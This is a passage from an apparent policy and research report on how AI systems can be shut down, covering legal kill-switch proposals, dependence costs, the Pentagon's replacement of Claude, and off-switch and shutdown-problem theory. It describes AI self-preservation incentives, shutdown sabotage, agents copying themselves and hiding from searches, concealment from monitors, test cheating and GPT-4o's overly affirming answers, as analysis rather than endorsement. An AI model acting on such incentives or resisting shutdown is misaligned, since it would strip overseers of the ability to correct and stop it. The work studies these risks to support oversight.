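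Confirming a shutdown is simple if one company runs the whole service, because it can check for any further activity. It is much harder if an agent may have copied itself to other machines. Suppose investigators check 300 randomly chosen machines in a network of 50,000 and find no copy. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of the machines, or about 500, have one. If the agent can hide from searches, that upper limit would be higher.

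The June shutdown of Anthropic's models mostly tested how a shutdown order is carried out, since the government had already decided by the time its letter arrived. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception* reports that both models were off everywhere by midnight, and that Anthropic had released them only three days earlier. The speed of that shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a model could be shut off after hospitals had built it into their work for five years.

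### Copies that nobody can recall

An open-weight model is harder to shut off because anyone can download its parameters. The developer can close its own service and delete the files from its website, file-hosting companies can remove their copies, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. But none of them can delete the copies people have already downloaded. The developer may not know who has one, so it can't warn everyone about a fault.

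Suppose 10,000 people have copies of a model and 99% of them delete it when asked. About 100 copies remain, and any one of them can be copied thousands of times. If each person decides independently, the chance that all 10,000 copies are deleted is 0.99^10,000, which is effectively zero.

Shutting down most copies of a model works fairly well against errors that nobody wants, but much less well against abilities that some people want. If the model drops lines from bilingual claims, most users will want to stop or fix it once they hear about the fault, and removing 99% of the copies may prevent nearly all the harm. If the model can help people make weapons, the 1% of users who keep it may include those most likely to use it that way.

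Closed models can have the same problem on a smaller scale if a thief steals the parameters or the developer licenses a private copy, as in the Brown example. The developer can then shut off only the copies it runs itself.

Finding the remaining copies is difficult partly because running a model takes far less equipment than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word-piece of training text. Take a model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion word-pieces:

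6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

A server with eight AI chips might manage 3 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, one server would take about 63 years to train this model, and finishing in three months would take about 250 servers. Producing one word-piece takes only about two operations per parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 operations. If each parameter takes up one byte, the whole model is 100 gigabytes, which fits in a single server's memory.

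A company with a hundred million customers still needs large data centres to serve them, and these are easy to find. But a single copy used by a criminal group could run in an ordinary office. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that the sites able to run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites able to produce it. A government could therefore know about every large training project in the country and still not know where the resulting models are running.

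Once people have downloaded a model, restrictions can limit its spread but can't undo its release. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website, AI leaders and US officials are undecided about whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose abilities are quickly approaching those of leading American models. A US ban might stop American firms from using Kimi K3 openly, but copies elsewhere would still work.

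### Laws that require or order a stop

If an owner refuses to shut down a system, someone else needs the legal authority to require it. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September, the Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track a separate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

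California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September that required recommendations but did not create a shutdown power. The proposals under consideration included a compulsory emergency shutoff for the most advanced models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The recommendations, which followed on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

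Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state". Whether a system is high-risk depends on what people use it for, such as hiring or credit scoring, not on the size of the model. The UK government has rejected a shutdown power.

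| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a system | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | The person overseeing its use |
| When | After a serious incident | In an emergency | Whenever the overseer sees a need |
| Main target | Costly systems with high revenue | Powerful AI models | Systems with high-risk uses |
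| Legal status | Bill in committee | Needs legislation | Enacted, with duties that start later |

The US and Californian proposals would help if a company refused to act. Article 14 itself gives no official the power to order a stop, but it would help if staff noticed a problem and had no way to stop the system. It is also the only one of the three that explicitly requires the system to stop in a safe state, which matters when other programs rely on its output.

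### What the US bill would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to companies that operate AI systems and offer them to others. It would cover only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from running, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

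The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. First the Secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
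- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Under the bill, a company that received an order to stop would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance through audits, inspections or technical evidence.

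It does less to speed up detection. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the agent deleting files in the example required a decision within seconds. The Californian recommendations would cut the state's existing 15-day limit for critical incidents to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). That would still be too slow if an agent were spreading between computers. Both deadlines are better suited to incidents that develop over weeks.

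A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company earning $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. A very large company could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to stop, at least until a court intervened.

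The revenue requirement could also delay when the power applies. If regulators treated each new model as a separate technology, one released in June would have earned nothing the year before, so the power would not cover it. The power would apply only after the model had earned a great deal of money, by which time many customers might depend on it. Regulators could avoid this by treating successive models as one technology, and the bill lets the department update its definitions by rule.

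The bill might not cover the Brown example at all. The mid-sized firm that controls the agent probably earns less than $500 million from it, and the developer that earns more cannot stop it. The bill also may not cover a developer that only publishes parameters for download, because it applies to companies that provide AI through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Even if the bill did cover such a developer, the developer could not carry out an order to stop everyone else's copies.

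The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. If an agent broke out of a developer's test and damaged another company's computers, lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applied. Either way, the requirement that the company already offer the system to others would exclude many unreleased models.

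### The case for a shutdown power and the objections

The main argument for giving government the power to shut off a model is that the company bears the cost of stopping it, while much of the harm from leaving it on falls on others. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where one is easy to build. A fine can change those incentives, though probably less for the richest companies. Lost Coast Outpost describes California's proposed power as meant for cases where companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong.

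Supporters also want to settle the procedure before an emergency. In *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu calls for "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June order supports their case. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues, in an article summarised by Small Wars Journal, that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The Commerce Department relied on export control law for the order. According to Harmonious Discourse, the department held no hearing before sending its one-page letter, which rested on no published rule that a company could have read beforehand.

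The AI Kill Switch Act would limit this power as well as grant it. The department would have to report each order to Congress, and the company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. But a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The department would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. A company that had done nothing wrong could lose a week of business before a judge saw the case.

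Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. This is a fair criticism of the Californian proposals, which are not yet law. The US bill names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who would order a shutdown, and partly clarifies what would be shut off by listing the possible actions.

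The bill is much weaker on when a shutdown would be justified. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is a definite threshold, but "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could describe many minor failures. An agent that cheats on a customer's programming task to pass a faulty test arguably pursues such a goal. Even the best model in Gray Swan's tests sometimes cheated, so the department could probably find a covered incident for almost any widely used agent. A shutdown order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would help if a court enforced it. Requiring serious actual or imminent harm would set a clearer limit and let officials act shortly before a disaster, whereas the bill's test for deaths and damage is met only afterwards.

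Another objection is that the switch itself would be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depended on those passwords would fail when people needed it. Criminals or a hostile government with access to a working switch could turn off a service that hospitals rely on. These risks are a strong reason to protect the switch and keep a separate way of stopping the machines, but a weaker reason to have no switch, because developers can already turn off their hosted models and already need to protect that ability.

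Colgan and colleagues object, more practically, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act does better when the developer runs the model, because it requires a working shutdown capability and a check that the company has used it. It provides little for cases in which someone else runs the copies. Officials would still need a way to find the machines, reach their operators and deal with their backup power.

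The bill also does little to address what happens to customers after a shutdown. The department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It would not have to impose that requirement, and the bill does not require customers such as hospitals and insurers to keep their own fallback.

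## How reliance on a system makes stopping it costly

A developer can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but a hospital that has no other way of writing discharge letters starts losing time at once. *Can't we just unplug it?* counts this kind of dependence among six properties that can make a system hard to shut down:

- rapidity: the system's power or effects grow faster than people can react
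- imperceptibility: people don't notice its power, or the harm it is leading to, until late
- robustness: it has no single point of failure, so people must find and stop many parts
- dependence: other valuable things rely on it and would suffer if it stopped
- defence: it can protect itself, for example by hacking, persuasion or legal means
- expansionism: it copies itself or grows, so there is more and more to stop

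Dependence, defence or expansionism alone can be enough to make a system hard to shut off. According to the essay, dependence will probably cause trouble first, and developers who compete for customers have a reason to encourage it. Defence and expansionism are more likely to appear later, with far more capable systems.

### Where dependence comes from

How much people lose when a system stops, and for how long, depends on what ties them to it.

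Technical connections are the most visible form of reliance. The insurer's fraud check is built for claims in the exact format its model produces, and engineers have written and tested instructions that suit that model. Switching to another model would require new instructions and tests, which is tedious work, but engineers know how to do it.

Lost skill can take longer to repair. Suppose the insurer once had 20 clerks who each processed 50 claims a day, and now has four. Whenever the model is off, 800 claims a day join the backlog. Hiring 16 people would not fix this immediately, because the new clerks wouldn't know what the old ones knew about unusual cases. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls this loss "capability debris" and warns that organisations often expect the skill to return on its own once the system has gone. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in 1983 that people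 who no longer do the routine work are badly prepared to step in when the machine fails.

A firm may also have nothing to switch to. Sometimes a good replacement exists, but nobody can use it until a regulator or an army approves it.

Contracts add their own costs. If the insurer has promised to settle claims within ten days, it may owe compensation for delays during a month without the model. Contracts don't always protect the customer from the supplier, either. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes "withdrawal leverage": because a supplier can suspend, narrow or reprice its service, it has bargaining power over a customer whose work depends on its model and who can't easily stop using it.

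Finally, some people have a stake in keeping the system on, such as staff who like their tools, managers who chose them and companies that sell them. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that people struggle to agree on who should give up what even over climate change and energy, where the case is relatively clear. The risks of AI are more ambiguous. Opponents of a shutdown are sometimes right, though, because the people who use a system every day often know best what would be lost by stopping it.

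### A rule for when to stop

Let p be the probability that a system will do serious harm if it stays on, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of stopping. If stopping would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile on average when p × H is greater than C. Dividing by H gives:

stop when p > C / H

Suppose a system could cause $10 billion in harm. If stopping it costs $50 million, people should stop it once the probability of harm exceeds 0.5%. If more firms come to rely on it and stopping it costs $2 billion, the threshold rises to 20%. People would then tolerate a probability of harm 40 times as high, even though the system is no less dangerous.

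A higher threshold also requires stronger evidence. Suppose people put the probability of harm at 0.1% before any warning. To raise it to 0.5%, a warning must be about five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. To raise it to 20%, the warning must be about 250 times as likely. A handful of strange complaints might be enough to reach 0.5%. Reaching 20% could take a long investigation or an actual accident, and the investigation will probably be slower if nobody foresaw the failure and no test for it exists.

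A tested fallback lowers the threshold again. If it can do 85% of the work, stopping costs $300 million instead of $2 billion, and the threshold falls from 20% to 3%. An untested fallback with an even chance of working lowers the expected cost of stopping only to $1.15 billion and the threshold to 11.5%. Maintaining a fallback costs money every year. If the chance of having to stop in a given year is 1%, a fallback that would then save $1.7 billion is worth $17 million a year, before counting any harm that an earlier stop would prevent.

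The rule assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If half the harm would happen anyway, perhaps because other people are running downloaded copies, the threshold doubles to 40%. The rule also assumes that every stop causes the same loss, although an hour's pause may cause almost none. Finally, it leaves out the effects of waiting, which can bring better evidence or more damage.

The rule also leaves out who bears each cost. Suppose the developer would lose $50 million of the $2 billion in revenue and its customers would lose the rest. If the developer expected to pay only $100 million in compensation for the harm, it would want to stop only when the probability passed 50%. If it were liable for the full $10 billion, it would want to stop at 0.5%, well below the 20% at which stopping is worthwhile once its customers' losses are counted. Companies can therefore have reason to stop too late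 or too early, depending on whose losses they can ignore. Counting every loss in dollars also hides the difference between a shop's lost sales and a patient's missed treatment.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The US government's break with Anthropic in 2026 lets us compare how disruptive people expected a withdrawal to be with what happened. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. The two sides then fell out because Anthropic insisted on limits to using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. PBS reported that President Donald Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already part of military platforms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated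 the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026.

Later that month, people inside the Pentagon and its contractors predicted a slow and painful removal. Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) quotes Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, as saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The software company Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and would have to rebuild them. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Others were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to automate tasks. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, expecting a settlement before the deadline.

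The removal went faster than Saunders's estimate. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. A month later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the removal came more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. The removal therefore took between seven and eight months.

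We know the dates with much more certainty than the costs. Sankar's company sells the platform, Michael was defending the department's own decision, and the staff who complained in March liked Claude and wanted to keep it. An IT contractor told Reuters that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said in September that Maven's users found Grok much faster than Claude and liked newer versions of ChatGPT better. The contractor and Michael could both be right, since the models changed between their statements. But these are opinions about the tools, not measurements of how many hours of work the Pentagon lost.

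Some of the delay had little to do with engineering. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting only on 25 September. For most of the period, staff could reasonably hope that the order would be reversed, which gave them a reason to keep the old system available.

The Pentagon also wasn't trying to stop a system it believed was about to fail. Reuters' sources said in March that Claude had supported US operations in the conflict with Iran and remained in use despite the blacklisting. The case is good evidence that a large organisation can replace a model it relies on if it has half a year or more, but we can't learn much from it about how disruptive it would be to stop the same model at an hour's notice.

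Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". By October it was using models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and application developers could choose among them. This is close to what Wei and Shu had recommended in March. They call a model replaceable if the system around it can swap in another, or run in a reduced mode, without losing its rules, its records or human authority. In their design, software converts every model's output into a common format before anything else uses it, and the rules about who must approve what stay outside the supplier's model. They say buyers should ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

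Wei and Shu argue for their design but do not test it in an experiment. Maven's move partly supports their argument, because the platform kept working, but only after Palantir had time to adapt it. Their design could also shift an organisation's dependence from the model to the platform, which may be very hard to replace even if the organisation can change models in an afternoon.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

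When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. By February 2026, according to OpenAI, only about 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some of them protested again, but the company permanently retired the model that month.

Most of these users had no software to rebuild, but a more capable model didn't talk to them the way GPT-4o did. *Can't we just unplug it?* predicted that emotional dependence might create as much pressure against shutdowns as economic dependence. The GPT-4o case partly supports this, since a fairly small group reversed a large company's decision. But the reversal lasted only six months, and only while the company could satisfy the group cheaply by leaving an old model running.

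Some users' attachment to GPT-4o and the harm alleged in lawsuits over it may have had the same cause. The plaintiffs blamed its overly affirming answers, and its warmth was a large part of what those users wanted to keep. If the cause was the same, the people most opposed to stopping a system can include those it is hurting most, and their protests would be a poor measure of what they would lose by its removal.

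### Chinese models inside American products

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairs warned that if the models become entrenched, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

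Those figures come from an older case, the removal of telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee recall that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Another House committee had warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The committees write that replacing AI models "can take months of work". Their chairs expect the same pattern to repeat, so Smalley's summary describes their fear fairly, but the years and billions are an analogy, not an estimate of what replacing AI models would take.

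The companies' estimates of how long it would take to replace a model vary with how they use it. The food delivery firm DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Such heavy use doesn't necessarily make a model hard to replace, since DoorDash's six-month estimate came from one model's place in a larger system.

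Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere built a flagship coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. According to the foreword, companies can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and pass it on inside other products. This makes models harder to locate than radios on a mast. The chairs therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, so that buyers can tell what they are running.

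However, open-weight models remove one form of dependence. DoorDash and Airbnb had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A developer also cannot switch off the copies they downloaded, so it has less of the leverage that Wei and Shu describe. It can still change the terms for later versions, and according to the foreword, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

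### Horizon and faults that people knew about

Reliance can keep a faulty system in service even if it learns nothing from data and its faults are public. In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that didn't exist, and prosecutors used its figures to convict hundreds of people who ran branches. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. More than five years later, branches were still using an updated version while the Post Office struggled to build a replacement.

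Thousands of branches recorded their sales and payments through Horizon, so switching it off without a substitute would have closed most of the business. The judge found the version in use by 2019 more robust than earlier ones, so leaving it on was less reckless than it sounds. The Post Office also had a stake in the system, because admitting its faults meant admitting that the convictions were unsafe.

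The worst harm came from prosecutions, which the Post Office could have ended without shutting down Horizon. It stopped bringing such cases in the mid-2010s, years before a replacement was ready. The difficulty of withdrawing Horizon therefore explains why the software stayed in use, but not why the prosecutions went on for so long. People who depend on a system too heavily to remove it may still be able to stop acting on some of its outputs.

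The cases look rather different once predictions and results are apart:

| System | Predicted time or cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon | 12 to 18 months for certification | Removal took seven to eight months, with no reliable figure for lost work |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | No comparable forecast | OpenAI reversed the first removal within days and retired the model six months later |
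| DoorDash's Chinese models | Six months for one, almost immediate for most others | No forced removal so far |
| Chinese models across the US | "Months of work" to replace, or years and billions if they follow Huawei's path | No forced removal so far |
| Horizon | Post Office plans for a replacement, which slipped | Still in use more than five years after the court's ruling |

The forecast was too high in the one AI case with both a forecast and a result, but one case can't show that such forecasts usually are. People who want to keep a system and politicians who want to prevent its adoption both have a reason to exaggerate how hard it is to remove. Horizon shows the risk of the opposite mistake, which is to trust the owner's schedule for replacing a system.

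### What remains after withdrawal

Switching a system off doesn't return an organisation to how it was before the system arrived. Frimpong sorts what remains into six kinds of debris: damaged trust, unsettled responsibility, lost skill, corrupted records, altered routines and lasting disadvantage for the people the system harmed.

These affect the decision to stop in different ways. Lost skill and altered routines add to the cost of stopping, so they belong in C. Corrupted records reduce what stopping achieves. If the insurer switches off its model, the claims with missing lines stay in its database, and the fraud check can keep flagging them until someone corrects them. The remaining kinds are mostly harms from when the system was running. They are a reason to have stopped sooner, so counting them as costs of stopping would be a mistake.

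Frimpong's best evidence concerns those earlier harms. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This is strong evidence that harm can outlast a system by years, but it doesn't show that the tax authority found it hard to work without the system.

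There is less evidence that people keep a system's habits after it is withdrawn. Amazon developed a hiring tool between 2014 and 2017 that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Frimpong suggests that recruiters could have kept some of its screening habits after Amazon dropped it, but concedes that this is an inference and that nobody has documented such an effect. Companies rarely publish what happens after they abandon a system. Frimpong proposes a withdrawal checklist that would have organisations keep a record of the decisions the system influenced, review what went wrong, repair the damage and name who is responsible for the rest. Following the checklist would also produce the kind of evidence that is missing in Amazon's case.

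### Replacing one model and doing without AI

Many firms switch models without much trouble. Lindy, a startup with just over two dozen employees, was spending more on Anthropic's models than on its payroll. It moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model that Lindy's founder described as ten times cheaper, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled 4.5% of the text that US companies processed in the first half of 2025. Startmag reports that their share has exceeded 30% every week since 8 February 2026.

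Switching models is often easy because many providers accept requests in much the same format, so a programmer may have to change little more than an address and the model's name. Developers also retire old models on published schedules, which forces customers to practise switching. A firm that has moved to a new model every year has tested much of what it would need to do in an emergency.

This is evidence against the claim that deployment makes a model hard to stop, but it comes mostly from favourable cases. People who use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching simple. Lindy switched when it suited the company, and saved money. In an emergency stop, there is no time to compare answers or rewrite instructions, and every other customer of the same model may be looking for a replacement at the same time.

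Customers who can easily switch to another model lose less from a shutdown, but the developer may lose them for good. After US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline in June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model. Fortune (2026) quotes Angelopoulos of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, as saying that restricting an American model can "immediately create an opening for a Chinese competitor". A developer whose customers can switch could be more reluctant to pause a model voluntarily than one whose customers must wait.

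In most of these cases, one AI model replaced another. The Pentagon moved from Claude to its competitors, and during the same months some of its officials were relying more on AI in general. One told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring any product to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The Pentagon was probably becoming more dependent on AI even as it reduced its dependence on one supplier.

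Replacing one model is much easier than replacing all of them, but it can still be difficult. Suppose three providers each handle a third of all work and run at 80% of capacity. If one stops, the other two can take on only half of its work, leaving a sixth of the total undone. A substitute may also have the same fault as the model it replaces, since different models often make the same mistakes. If the insurer's new model also drops lines from bilingual claims, clerks have to process those claims by hand despite the switch.

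There is little direct evidence on whether organisations could do without AI. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel within about a year of adopting Claude could still do at least some of their old tasks, though more slowly. People who had learned those tasks before AI arrived were still working there. In ten years many of them will have left, and their successors may never have done the work without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing decisions to AI doesn't amount to a permanent loss of human control as long as people keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how likely such a loss is. It suggests that organisations could already measure how much of their essential work they could still do after a week without any AI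 model.

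## When a system has reason to avoid being stopped

The insurer's managers may put off stopping their model because they need its work, but the model does nothing to prevent them. A system that resisted shutdown could be hard to stop even if nobody relied on it.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

The usual reason to expect a system to avoid being stopped is that it can't finish its work once it is off. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-preservation helps with almost any other goal, so sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend towards it unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency.

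In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot has the goal of fetching coffee. Suppose success is worth 100 points, there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, and disabling the switch loses the robot five points. The robot then averages 90 points if it leaves the switch alone and 95 if it disables it. Survival itself earns no points, and the result would be the same if the goal were to cure a disease. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite this default incentive to resist them.

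The argument assumes that the system chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal, and that no other goal outweighs the benefit of staying on. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, one of which could be to respect people's wishes. The argument also assumes that the system plans far enough ahead for a later shutdown to matter, and that it represents itself as something people can switch off. A chess program selects moves to win, but it can't plan around the computer's power button because it represents only the chessboard. Hägele and colleagues' results on long tasks suggest that a system may also behave too inconsistently to pursue any goal for long.

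Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which an agent can either shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms that leave it further options. If shutdown were one of ten possible outcomes and we assigned their values at random, shutdown would be the best only about one time in ten.

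However, developers don't assign goals at random. Thorstad makes this objection to a related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which treats every goal consistent with a system's training as equally likely. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either, even if its training included no albino snakes. Similarly, a model that has learned to stop when asked may also stop in situations its training didn't cover.

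### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, the machine's only aim is to benefit a human, and it is considering an action whose value to the human is u. It doesn't know u, but it can assign probabilities to the possible values. It has three choices:

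1. Act at once, which yields u.
2. Switch itself off, which yields 0.
3. Defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human either allows it, which yields u, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

If the human knows u, they will allow the action when u is positive and stop it when u is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over the values of u the machine considers possible. Deferring is never worth less than the other two choices, because the human picks the better outcome in every case.

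For example, let u be +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2:

| Choice | If u is +10 | If u is −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | +10 | 0 | 8 |

The machine gains by deferring even though it expects the action to be good, because the human prevents the loss in the bad case. Deferring helps only if the human's choice depends on u. If the machine were switched off at random half the time, as in a power cut, waiting would be worth 2 and the machine would do better to act at once.

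The machine also has to be uncertain about u. If it were sure that u was +10, it would have nothing to learn from the human, and any chance of a mistaken shutdown would be a pure loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should give machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives.

### Human error and misleading signals

People make mistakes about when to stop a machine. Suppose the human misjudges either case with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

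value of deferring = 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

With a 10% error rate, deferring is worth 6.8, which is still better than acting. At an error rate of one third, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting. Above that, the machine does better to act without asking.

The limit depends on how confident the machine is. Let G be what the good cases contribute to the average value of acting, and L the average loss from the bad cases. In the example, G is 8 and L is 4. If acting looks better than switching off, the machine should defer only while

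e < L / (G + L)

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which this limit is very low. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. It considers every value of u between −10 and 90 equally likely, so G is 40.5 and L is 0.5. Booking at once is worth 40, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. An answer can be misleading because the assistant mishears it, or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself.

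So the guarantee is weakest when a machine is confident and wrong, which is when people would most want it to defer. A machine should sometimes overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Neth agrees that a machine can reasonably ignore an order if its beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly. If they have to give the machine accurate initial beliefs about those preferences instead, they face much the same problem.

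Neth also questions whether a machine would always value what it could learn by deferring. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome, an agent can prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading. A machine might also listen to the human and then carry on regardless, learning from the human without letting the human stop it.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each have information the other lacks, and giving either of them more can make the machine defer more or less, so better information does not reliably solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the original game for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and a designer could use that solution to predict when deference will fail. But the designer would have to know the machine's beliefs, and Neth notes that nothing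 in current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules these games assume. The games are therefore more useful for design ideas than for forecasting what today's models will do.

### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines how a system's preferences affect whether it can be shut down. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

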